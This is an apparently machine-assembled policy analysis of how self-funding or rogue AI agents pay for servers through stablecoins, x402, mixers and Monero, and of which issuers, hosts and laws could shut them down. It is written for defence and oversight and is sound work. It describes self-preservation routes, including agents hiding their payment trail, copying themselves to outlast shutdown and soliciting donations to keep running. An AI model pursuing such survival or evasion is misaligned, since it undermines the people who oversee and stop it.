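A freeze also doesn't undo purchases. If the agent had already paid for a month of hosting, its server would keep running until the month ended or the host shut it down. A freeze and a shutdown by the host work best together, because the freeze keeps the agent from paying a second host after the first disconnects it.

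### What US law requires of issuers

Circle and Tether could freeze tokens long before any US law on stablecoins required it. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires licensed issuers to be able to carry out a "lawful order", which the Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*) defines to include any "final and valid writ, process, order, rule, decree". Such orders may require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) tokens or to prevent their transfer, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

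The Act reaches foreign issuers indirectly. Exchanges and similar firms may not offer a foreign company's payment stablecoin unless the company is technically able to obey lawful orders, according to a summary by the House Financial Services Committee (2025). This matters for Tether, which has its headquarters in El Salvador. From July 2028, three years after enactment, those firms must also stop offering payment stablecoins from unlicensed issuers, though the summary mentions a process for foreign issuers. These rules do not prevent two self-custodial wallets from exchanging an unlicensed token directly.

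FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), the rule proposed in April, distinguishes the primary market, where people deal directly with the issuer, from the secondary market, where holders transfer tokens among themselves. An agent's x402 purchases are on the secondary market. Issuers would have to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions on both markets but could choose their own method (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The Blockchain Association, a trade group that represents much of the crypto industry, supports this part of the proposal, so there is little dispute over the power to freeze itself.

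But Sidley, another law firm, notes that the proposal would not require issuers to monitor the secondary market or report suspicious transfers on it. Blockaid objected in its comment to the Treasury that an issuer can't block transactions effectively unless it can see them in or near real time. Blockaid sells monitoring, so it would gain from a monitoring requirement, but its objection is reasonable in the case of agents. Under the proposal, Circle would have to obey an order to freeze a rogue agent's wallet, but it would have no duty to detect the wallet beforehand.

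The main dispute in 2026 has been about verifying customers' identities. FinCEN notes that stablecoin issuers currently count as money transmitters, which have to verify identities only for certain activities. In June, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed a stricter standard in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). An issuer would have to collect each customer's name, date of birth or formation, physical address and identification number, and verify who the customer is.

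The argument is over who counts as a customer. Under the proposal, a person who buys USDC from Circle or redeems it with Circle is a customer, but holding the tokens or sending them to someone else doesn't make anyone a customer. Suppose an agent earns 20 USDC by selling summaries and spends some of it on inference. Circle's contract would record both transfers, but Circle would have no duty to find out who controlled the wallet. If a person then redeemed the leftover tokens with Circle for dollars, that could make the person a customer.

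FinCEN and the banking regulators give a practical reason for stopping there. A contract that processes a transfer doesn't receive the information needed to verify anyone's identity. Treating every holder as a customer would require issuers to identify people all over the world, which the regulators think would be nearly impossible and could "cripple the industry".

The Blockchain Association agrees and adds a legal argument. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Blockchain Association Supports Federal Agencies' Proposed CIP Rules for Stablecoin Issuers*, it points to the Act's wording, which requires verification of "account holders with the permitted payment stablecoin issuer". That phrase doesn't easily cover someone who received USDC from a stranger.

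PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reports that regulators want the rule to go further and explicitly cover secondary-market firms that have their own customers. That would be more workable than identifying every holder, since an exchange already deals directly with its users.

The choice between these two positions makes little difference for agents, though, because neither would identify the holder of a self-custodial wallet who never deals with an issuer or an exchange, such as an agent that both earns and spends USDC. Only a duty to identify every holder would do that, and the regulators are probably right that issuers couldn't carry it out. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying addresses on Base alone, and anyone can create more in seconds. A rule for companies that run wallets on behalf of agents would be easier to enforce, but people could avoid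 it by moving to wallets that no company runs.

The consultation on the identity rule ended on 21 August. The regulators proposed giving issuers 12 months to comply once the rule is final, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Leads Govt Agencies in Customer ID Rules for Stablecoin Issuers*. Even if the rule became final at the end of 2026, it would not bind issuers until late 2027.

### How much agents really spend

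When Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets, it advertised x402 as "battle-tested with over 50M transactions". Much larger counts have followed, and people often treat them as a measure of AI agents' spending. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock that attributes $73 million of payments to AI agents. Others count only x402 payments and get a lower total.

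| Count | Period and blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026; all blockchain payments it attributes to agents | 176 million | $73 million |
| Hodge | Since May 2025; Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026; Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | Since May 2025; x402 after adjustments | not given | $15.0 million |
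| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026; Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |

The spread arises partly because x402 payments are hard to recognise. The blockchain doesn't record the 402 request and reply, which happen between two computers. It records only a USDC transfer that looks like any other made with a signed permission. Ling and colleagues found that all such transfers on Base total $772 million, while everything sent by the addresses that relay them totals $42.3 billion, which includes unrelated business. Their own count of $44.1 million includes only signed-permission transfers relayed by a known facilitator.

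Even that total includes a lot of money that operators paid to themselves. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an operator can make millions of such payments at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments could be reproduced for about $355,583 in fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. If Coinbase's count of 50 million included those payments, they made up about half of it.

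To find less obvious cases, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and went. One operator, lnpay, gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own collecting address, and 98% of that money returned to the original funder. Because the other 2% went elsewhere, Ling and colleagues don't count these payments as provably fictitious. They use that label only for payments from a wallet to itself and payments within groups of wallets that no money ever left, which together made up 21% of the payments on Base. Another 64%, including lnpay's, passed between linked wallets in groups that were not fully closed. These may not be fake, since a company managing wallets for many real agents could leave the same pattern. The remaining 15% went to addresses that Ling and colleagues couldn't link to the payer, though some of those may still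 share an owner with the payer.

Speculation explains some of the rest. crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that much of the early activity came from people buying PING, a joke cryptocurrency they could get only by paying through x402.

Hodge also tried to estimate how much came from AI agents. He started with $52.7 million and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely commerce. His lenient test then counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. His strict test also required that the payer had kept this up for months and had either registered as an agent or paid more than one seller.

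Agents account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that commerce, depending on the test, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Most of the money moving over x402 does not come from AI agents on either test. Hodge also reports that agents have been spending about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, close to what the strict test implies.

His range is still much less certain than it looks. An agent that buys the same weather report every morning at a fixed price fails both tests, as he acknowledges, while a script that buys different things passes the lenient one. He also appears to count addresses rather than owners, so lnpay's 337 wallets would count as 337 buyers. A payer whose purchases average more than a dollar can't count as an agent, which may exclude some of the purchases that matter most here. A server with a GPU costs $1.10 an hour at prim.sh, so an agent that bought a week of it in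 one payment would spend about $185.

Other evidence nevertheless supports a low figure. After excluding payments between wallets they had linked to each other, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, and some of those sellers may still have been connected to their payers. Up to $20.3 million in payments might be genuine, but they couldn't tell who received most of it. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these used only 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10. The $187,861 covers sales to anyone, human or machine, so its closeness to Hodge's strict estimate is partly a coincidence. Still, such a small total makes it hard to believe that agents spent anything like $73 million on services.

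Jin and colleagues are more optimistic and see a market for small, repeated services with a broad range of sellers. They found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers on Base in 30 days. But five sellers for every buyer is a strange ratio for such a market. Many of those sellers are probably extra addresses belonging to the same few operators, given what Ling and colleagues found when they grouped wallets by owner.

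The sums are small even relative to an agent's running costs. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, as one model developer reported, $5,000 to $11,000 a month would run about seven to fifteen agents, provided they bought nothing else. A rogue agent could still hide quite easily among the other payments. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days, averaging about five cents each, and an agent's payment looks the same on the blockchain as a script's.

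## Tornado Cash, Monero and untraceable payments

Circle can freeze USDC, but no company can freeze bitcoin or ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Mixers and privacy coins can also make payments hard to trace. The US government kept sanctions on one mixer, Tornado Cash, for more than two and a half years, although nobody owned it or could switch it off. These sanctions are the longest test so far of what a state can do about a payment program without an owner.

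### How a mixer breaks the link

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically when someone sends them a request. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals-court opinion that later ruled against the sanctions, describes how the mixing works. A user deposits ether into a pool that accepts only one amount, such as 1 ETH or 100 ETH, and receives a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The contract checks that the code belongs to one of the deposits without revealing which one.

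The deposit and the withdrawal both remain visible on the ledger, but the link between them is hidden. If five people each put 1 ETH into a pool and 1 ETH is then withdrawn to a new address, an investigator with no other information has a 1 in 5 chance of guessing whose it was. With n equal deposits the chance is 1/n, or 1% for a pool of 100.

The deposits must be equal for this to work. If one person had put in 37 ETH and everyone else 1 ETH, a withdrawal of 37 ETH would identify that person. An investigator who can use outside information to rule out 990 of 1,000 depositors raises the chance of guessing right from 0.1% to 10%. If enough users leave a mixer, the rest also become easier to trace, which gave the sanctions some chance of working even though nobody could turn the contracts off.

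Some users had innocent reasons to want privacy. One of the people who sued over the sanctions had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort, because he worried that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. But Willett also reports that more than 65% of North Korea's illicit crypto went through mixers in 2021, up from 21% in 2019.

### What Monero hides

A mixer is an optional service on an otherwise public ledger, whereas Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014, builds concealment into ordinary payments.

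Monero hides the sender with a ring signature, which proves that one member of a group authorised a payment without showing which member. The software fills the group with decoys from other people's past transactions. In August 2022 Monero's developers set the group size at 16, with one real source and 15 decoys, and they have since worked on replacing these small groups with a much larger one. Monero hides the recipient by sending each payment to a one-time address that only the recipient can recognise. It hides the amount by recording it in a form that lets the network check that the sums balance without revealing the amount. Zcash, another privacy coin, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which Allen and colleagues describe as a way to prove that you know a secret without disclosing it.

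A single Monero payment has only 16 possible sources, compared with 1,000 for a withdrawal from a large Tornado Cash pool, but the number multiplies as the money moves. Each possible source has 16 possible sources of its own, so there are up to 256 candidates after two payments and 4,096 after three. An investigator also cannot look up a Monero address's balance and history, as anyone can with bitcoin or ether.

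Monero doesn't conceal payments perfectly. Many payments in its early years had no decoys, and an exchange that sold Monero still knows who bought it. Monero has no issuer that could freeze it, so a government that wanted to stop Monero itself would face much the same problem that the US Treasury faced with Tornado Cash.

### Sanctions on a program without an owner

A group of developers uploaded the first Tornado Cash contracts in 2019. They could alter the pool contracts until 2020, when they held what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants, to give up that power. Afterwards, at least 20 of the contracts could not be changed or removed by anyone, including the developers.

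On 8 August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the mixer. The listing included Tornado Cash's website, 37 of its contracts and a donation address. In November the Treasury replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, officials accused the mixer of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The $7 billion may well include innocent deposits, since prosecutors later put the stolen money at over $1 billion.

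Six users sued the Treasury. The sanctions rested mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the ruling on 26 November 2024. Judge Willett wrote in the court's opinion that property is something people can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, he concluded that they weren't property. Even the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

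The Treasury replied that its regulations count contracts and services as property, and that Tornado Cash profits from its contracts. Willett answered that the regulations list only things that people can own, and that any fees came from other contracts, not the unchangeable ones. The district court had compared the contracts to vending machines. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) recounts that the appeals court answered that a vending machine, unlike the unchangeable contracts, has an owner.

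This reasoning would give a rogue agent little protection, because people can own its servers, its model and its coins. It is less clear whether sanctions law covers an agent at all, since the 1977 law is about foreign countries and nationals, and an agent that has escaped from an American company is neither. The Fifth Circuit didn't need to decide whether Tornado Cash itself counted as a "person", because the property question settled the case. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the law.

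The Treasury didn't appeal, so the Supreme Court never considered the question, and the Fifth Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, presenting the removal as its own choice rather than something the court required. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, refers to "novel legal and policy issues".

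### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Governments can arrest the developers of a program even when they cannot shut the program down. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling left the Justice Department's power to prosecute largely intact. Dutch authorities arrested one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, in 2022, and US prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023.

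Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a Manhattan jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. After five days of deliberation, the jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on both, starting between 5 and 12 October. They kept the sanctions charge even though the Treasury had lifted the sanctions a year earlier, because the charge concerns what Storm allegedly did while they were in force.

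Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts. At a hearing in April 2026, his lawyers argued that maintaining legal software for ordinary people didn't make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped the launderers and profited from them. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, Failla ended the hearing without ruling. That left his conviction in place, the other two charges unresolved and Storm free on $2 million bail.

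An earlier mixer, Bitcoin Fog, was a simpler target because it had an operator, Roman Sterlingov. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court has upheld his conviction. Imprisoning the person who runs a mixer can close it, but imprisoning Storm would not prevent any withdrawals from the Tornado Cash pools, although it might discourage other people from building something similar. Similarly, an agent released without an operator could keep running after its creator went to prison.

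### How much the sanctions reduced use

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened to Tornado Cash between January 2020 and December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the August 2022 announcement:

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
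| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 |

Total transactions fell by about 72%, probably mostly because of changes in the services around the contracts rather than in the contracts themselves. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges began to block transactions involving its addresses. Users could still reach the pools without those websites or exchanges, but many evidently didn't bother or didn't want the legal risk.

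Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless think the mixer remained viable. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits built up again, and every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before them. But this comparison overstates the recovery, because the earlier average goes back to early 2020, when Tornado Cash was new. The table shows that after the announcement, withdrawals exceeded deposits by 34 a week, so the pools together must have held fewer deposits at the end of 2023 than just before the sanctions. Far fewer new addresses appeared, so those deposits may also have belonged to fewer people.

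The largest pool, for deposits of 100 ETH, lost the most by value, about 16,300 ETH of deposits a week. This may be the sanctions' most useful effect, because somebody laundering 10,000 ETH would need 100 deposits in that pool but 10,000 in the 1 ETH pool, and a burst of that many deposits would be hard to miss.

The study also looked at the companies that put transactions on the Ethereum ledger. A transaction takes effect only when it is part of a block, and specialist firms called builders choose what goes into most blocks. If every builder had left out Tornado Cash transactions, the mixer would have stopped working even though its contracts were still there. In the first year there was little sign of builders excluding them. After the district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including them within weeks.

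One large builder, Titan, kept processing Tornado Cash transactions and handled nearly all of those that still went through the big builders. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, and they are right that it had come to depend heavily on one firm. But that firm was enough to keep delays short when the other large builders refused. Titan built about 10.6% of blocks, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user would have waited around two minutes on average for Titan's next one.

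Money doesn't obviously explain why Titan included Tornado Cash transactions, since blocks containing them paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the builders who kept including them acted for "philosophical reasons". That is possible, but excluding transactions takes some effort, and a builder outside the United States may have seen no legal reason to make it.

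A rogue agent would be in a weaker position than Tornado Cash. Every full copy of the Ethereum ledger includes the mixer's contracts, and the operators of thousands of computers keep such copies for their own reasons, at no cost to the mixer. An agent needs particular machines to run its inference, and someone has to keep paying for them. But the episode shows that a boycott works badly when its target needs only one willing supplier.

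### Exchanges and the EU ban

Governments have had more success where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. Marino and Juels accept that the authorities can still exert control at "on- and off-ramps", the exchanges and other places where people swap crypto for regular currency or goods.

Several large exchanges have dropped Monero under regulatory pressure. OKX stopped trading it in January 2024 and Binance in February, and Kraken ended trading for customers in the European Economic Area that October. Monero kept working, but it became harder to buy and sell.

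The European Union will make such refusals compulsory. From 10 July 2027, its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid banks, other financial companies and crypto firms to keep accounts that conceal their customers' transactions, and it explicitly mentions "anonymity-enhancing coins". The rule covers companies that hold accounts for customers, though people often call it a ban on privacy coins. Europeans will still be able to keep Monero in a self-custodial wallet and send it to one another. A hosting company that accepted Monero as payment for its own servers would probably also be outside the rule, since it wouldn't be holding anyone's account.

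Tracing also works where money enters and leaves a mixer, even though investigators can't see inside it. Nobody knows whose money a particular withdrawal is, but everyone can see that it came from Tornado Cash, and an exchange can refuse it or ask the customer to explain. Innocent people may be affected. Willett pointed out that anyone can send you coins through Tornado Cash without your consent, and that under the sanctions you could have been liable for receiving them.

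Exchanges' records are less useful against an agent that spends its crypto directly. A thief usually wants dollars in the end, to buy a house or a car, but an agent may need only inference and servers.

### What untraceable money would buy an agent

If no seller of computing power accepts Monero, an agent with $1,000 of it can't pay for a server until it swaps the coins for something sellers do accept. For x402 payments, that is nearly always USDC. Whoever makes the swap can refuse, and may keep a record of the wallet that received the USDC. If an investigator obtains that record, Circle can freeze the wallet.

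The swap would still make the agent's past harder to trace. If the agent had stolen the money, investigators who knew the first address could no longer follow the ledger from there to the wallet that pays for its server. They would have to find the firm that made the swap, which might be in another country, and persuade it to help. That could add days or weeks to an investigation, which would help an agent that needs only one more hour to copy itself elsewhere. But the agent's spending would still be visible, and the agent would face the same risk each time it ran out of USDC.

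If some sellers do accept Monero, the agent can skip the swap. No issuer can freeze its money, no exchange sees the purchase, and investigators can't use the payment to find the server. This is a loss of control, though the seller still knows which machine it rented out and can switch it off. Investigators would have to find the machine through what it does, for example from the internet addresses it uses in an attack. They could then contact the host without tracing the payment.

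One small host would be enough to keep one agent running. At prim.sh's price, a fleet of 1,000 GPU servers would cost $26,400 a day. A seller with that much equipment would be easier to find than one with a single machine, and it would have to pay for its chips and electricity mostly in ordinary currency. If it were paid in Monero, it would need an exchange willing to convert large sums regularly, so exchanges that refuse Monero could restrict the agent through its supplier.

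A self-funding agent also can't wait as long as a human thief, because it has to pay for inference every day to keep running. The thief can leave stolen bitcoin alone for years until investigators lose interest.

### Does crypto make AI agents dangerous in a new way?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that it does, and that agents with only ordinary money would not cause the same kinds of harm. They blame four properties of crypto, each of which has limits:

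| Property | What Marino and Juels fear | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty: payments need no bank's approval | Nobody can freeze the agent's money or halt its payments | Issuers can freeze stablecoins, which agents mostly use |
| Immutability: nobody can undo a payment or delete a contract | Errors and thefts are permanent, and harmful contracts stay available | People can stop using a contract, as most Tornado Cash users did |
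| Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses, not names | Investigators can't tell which agent did something, or that an agent did it at all | The ledger is public, and many exchanges know their customers |
| Trustless transactions: a contract pays out automatically | Criminals and suppliers will work for an agent they have no reason to trust | The contract needs reliable information about whether the job was done |

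Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the contract, victims can't get their money back, and investigators may struggle to find the agent. Even if somebody shuts the agent down, the contract can keep taking people's money.

The part about deletion is convincing, because Tornado Cash kept running through more than two years of sanctions. But a pyramid scheme needs a steady supply of new victims, and they have to hear about it somewhere. If taking down websites and blocking transfers at exchanges removed nearly three quarters of Tornado Cash's business, similar measures could leave a pyramid scheme with far fewer victims, even though its contract would survive.

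Marino and Juels also mention real cases. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. Both cases are good evidence that mistakes with crypto are expensive and hard to reverse. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the agents, because their owners lost the money and presumably would have been happy to stop them.

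The argument about trustless transactions is weaker, at least for computing power. In theory, a contract could hold an agent's payment and release it once a supplier delivered. But a contract can receive information about the outside world only through a service called an oracle, and Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can prove where information came from, not that it is true. An agent hardly needs such a contract anyway. It can rent a server by the hour and pay in advance, so the seller has little reason to worry about who the customer is.

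A serious objection is that these are familiar crypto crimes with a new culprit. Lazarus stole just under a billion dollars' worth of crypto, by Willett's account, without needing an AI agent. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a greater scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them and develop dangerous abilities. These are good reasons to expect more crime, and perhaps crime that nobody intended, but they don't establish that the harms are "categorically new". A pyramid scheme, for example, takes its victims' money in the same way whether software or a person runs it.

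A better reply is that the police can arrest a person. They caught Pertsev, Storm and Sterlingov even though all three worked with tools designed for anonymity, and the prospect of prison deters at least some criminals. Tracing a rogue agent's money may lead to a machine with no person in charge of it. Prison can't deter the agent, and seizing the machine won't stop it if it has copies elsewhere. The same would be true if the agent had a bank account, so this is a reason to worry more about agents without operators than about crypto. Crypto adds to the problem by letting such an agent hold money without using anyone's identity.

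Marino and Juels suggest that developers test whether agents tend to misuse crypto before giving them access to it, and test all agents before release to see whether they can learn to use it unaided. They also suggest giving agents spending limits and wallets that require both the agent's signature and a human's. Exchanges and wallet companies would watch for signs of agent activity, and stablecoin companies could ask for proof, such as a fingerprint, that a human had approved an unusual payment.

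Most of these measures would help with an agent whose owner wants to keep control of it. They would help much less with an agent that somebody releases on purpose, because that person can skip the tests and leave out the second signature. The checks by stablecoin companies wouldn't depend on that person's cooperation, but they would cover only stablecoins.

Marino and Juels also want smart contracts to include kill switches to disable harmful ones. The Fifth Circuit's ruling gives developers a reason not to add them, because a contract that someone can change or turn off looks much more like property. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making a contract upgradeable may expose it to sanctions again. A developer who gives up all control, as Tornado Cash's developers did in 2020, puts the contract beyond the reach of sanctions, but Storm's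 conviction suggests that this may not protect the developer.

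## Automaton, an agent built to pay for its own hosting

Tornado Cash needs no income because the people who run the Ethereum ledger keep its contracts going for their own reasons. An AI agent, however, needs servers and inference, which its owner normally pays for. In February 2026 the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen released Automaton, free software for an agent that must pay for these itself and stops when its balance reaches zero. Wen presents it in the project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, as the first AI that can support, copy and improve itself with no person involved.

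An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, had some of the same features. Qu and colleagues describe it as a chatbot that managed a social-media account and a crypto wallet, but consider it only partly independent. The BBC reported in 2025 that it had become a crypto millionaire. Most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually a joke cryptocurrency ("meme coin"), so a platform can eliminate that income by changing its rules. Wen's agents are meant to sell services and spend the proceeds on the computers they run on.

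### How an Automaton runs

A person starts the software and gives it a name, the creator's wallet address and a "genesis prompt", the agent's starting instruction. The software creates an Ethereum wallet and uses the wallet's key to sign in to Conway Cloud, Wen's hosting service, which doesn't require a human account. There the agent can use stablecoins to rent Linux servers, register domain names and buy inference on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It might build a small website, charge other agents over x402 to use it, and spend the income on another day of hosting.

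In each turn of the agent's loop, the software shows the model the agent's balance and recent history, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out and reports the result. A separate program called the heartbeat checks the balance and runs scheduled jobs between turns. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, explains that heartbeats make an always-on agent expensive because each one uses inference. He says Wen combined existing components, including agent wallets, x402 and heartbeats, around the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

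Conway Research describes four "survival tiers". With a normal balance, the agent uses one of the strongest models. When the balance gets low, it switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops nonessential work. In the critical tier, it uses as little inference as possible and looks for "any path to revenue". The agent stops when its balance reaches zero.

The agent can edit its own code while it runs. The software logs each change, and the creator has the right to inspect the log. Every Automaton has a constitution of three laws, which it passes on to its copies. The agent must never harm anyone, must earn its living through honest work, and must not deceive people, although it may keep its strategy from strangers. The first law takes priority over the agent's survival.

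These laws are text that a language model may or may not follow, and the software's licence lets anyone rewrite them before starting an agent, although Conway Research calls them immutable. The critical tier also gives an agent a reason to interpret "honest work" loosely, because the agent has to look for any path to revenue. Qu and colleagues worry that self-funding agents in general may drift into spam or fraud as they adjust their methods to increase revenue, if those pay better, even if their developers never intended it. Wen's design could make the drift worse, because agents that earn money by any means get to make copies, while agents that earn none stop running.

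### Two weeks on $100

Suppose an Automaton has $100, spends $12 a day on servers and inference, and earns $5 a day. It loses $7 a day. An agent with balance B, daily costs c and daily revenue r lasts

B / (c − r) days, if c is greater than r

which here is 100 / 7, or about 14 days. These figures are invented. At the dollar an hour that one model developer reported, an agent that never rests would cost $24 a day, so $12 is on the cheap side.

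The survival tiers can make the money last much longer. Wen doesn't give a dollar amount for each tier, so suppose the agent switches to a cheaper model when it has $30 left, and that this cuts its costs to $7 a day. The first $70 lasts 10 days. After that the agent loses only $2 a day, so the last $30 lasts another 15 days, making 25 in all. But a cheaper model may also do worse work, and if revenue fell to $2 a day, the last $30 would be gone in 6 days. If instead costs fell to $5 a day and revenue didn't change, the agent would break even and could keep running indefinitely.

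Cutting off an agent's income is therefore a slow way to stop it. If the agent lost every customer on the first day, the $100 would still last more than 8 days at full cost, and longer in the cheaper tiers. The creator can also add money with a single command, so an agent that has run out of funds can presumably start again if its files survive.

Donations would also keep an Automaton running just as well as sales. Tom's Guide's *'I’m not trying to convince you of anything'* reports that an AI agent emailed Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, to ask him to help fund its continued existence. That agent may not have been an Automaton.

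A copy costs more than a day's hosting. According to Conway Research, a "successful" Automaton rents a new server, puts money in the copy's wallet, writes its genesis prompt and lets it run. Wen doesn't define success in dollars. A sensible condition would be

B ≥ s + g + m

where s is the cost of setting up the copy, g is the money the parent gives it, and m is what the parent keeps for itself. If setting up costs $5 and each agent should have $100 afterwards, the parent needs $205. The agent above will never get there, because it loses money every day. If it earned $15 a day instead of $5, it would gain $3 a day and could afford a copy after 35 days.

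A profitable agent can multiply by copying itself, but an agent can also make a copy too early, while it is still unprofitable, and run out of money sooner. If the losing agent split its $100 with a copy, each would have $50 and last about a week, or only about five days if they had to share the same $5 of income from customers.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Wen's website, web4.ai, announced that the first Automaton had been "born" and said, "It is running. It is earning," as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. Anyone can download the software and start an agent, but it is unclear whether any Automaton has covered its own costs for even a month. When Christopher wrote about the project three days after the announcement, nobody had verified that Conway Cloud could provide its services at any meaningful scale.

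In an interview on 19 February, which TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises, Wen said that thousands of Automatons were contacting GitHub, the site that hosts their code, to check for updates. That count includes any running program, whether or not it was profitable. He also said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

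That last remark is probably the best evidence available on whether the agents were covering their own costs, and it suggests that they weren't, since an agent that buys its own hosting doesn't need its maker's credit card. Wen could fairly reply that the project was two days old and that a new business usually needs some capital before it earns anything. He also expects most of the agents to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups. But he was vague about which strategies were making money, explaining that a profitable agent has no more reason to advertise its method than a human trader does. That may be true, but it also means that nobody else can check whether the strategies make money.

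The estimates of x402 payments don't suggest a large population of self-funding agents either. The monthly agent spending that Hodge found would support only about 14 to 30 agents at $12 a day each. Conway Cloud may take payments that he couldn't recognise, but it's still hard to fit thousands of paying Automatons into that total.

There are also good reasons to expect agents to struggle. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects on which one of the best agents of 2025 completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Newer models probably do better, but an agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. Qu and colleagues found no thorough benchmark that measured revenue and running costs together. In May, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey that sorts blockchain agents by independence, still placed agents that fund themselves from blockchain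 revenue among its emptiest categories. Dozens of trading agents were in use by then, but they worked within limits people had set.

According to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC, some of the money around Automaton came from traders buying a speculative token that purportedly passed part of its transaction fees to Wen. Interest in the project was therefore not evidence that its agents had found paid work.

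Each Automaton registers its wallet in ERC-8004, the public registry of agents, so anyone can see what the wallet receives. This could help settle the question, but an outsider would still have to work out which payments came from customers and which from the creator.

### Who could shut one down

An Automaton has a wallet that nobody else controls, but it depends on other people for nearly everything it buys.

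| What the agent needs | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Conway Cloud | Shut down one agent or all of them |
| Inference | Conway Cloud and the model developers behind it | Conway can refuse one agent, and a developer can refuse Conway |
| Money | The stablecoin's issuer | Freeze the wallet, but not credits the agent has already bought |
| Updates | Whoever runs the code's GitHub page | Publish a version that shuts itself down |

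Conway Cloud is by far the most powerful of these. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post, says that only the agent's own software is open, while the hosting, the accounts and the connection to the models run on Conway's closed servers. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI deal with Conway as a single customer rather than with individual Automatons. Either company could cut off every Automaton that uses its models by closing Conway's account, but it would need Conway's help to stop just one.

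Making copies does little to prevent a shutdown, because each new copy starts on another Conway server and the company can shut down parent and copy together. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence, that new copies appear faster than hosts remove them, assumes separate hosts. If one company hosts every copy, it can remove a thousand about as quickly as one.

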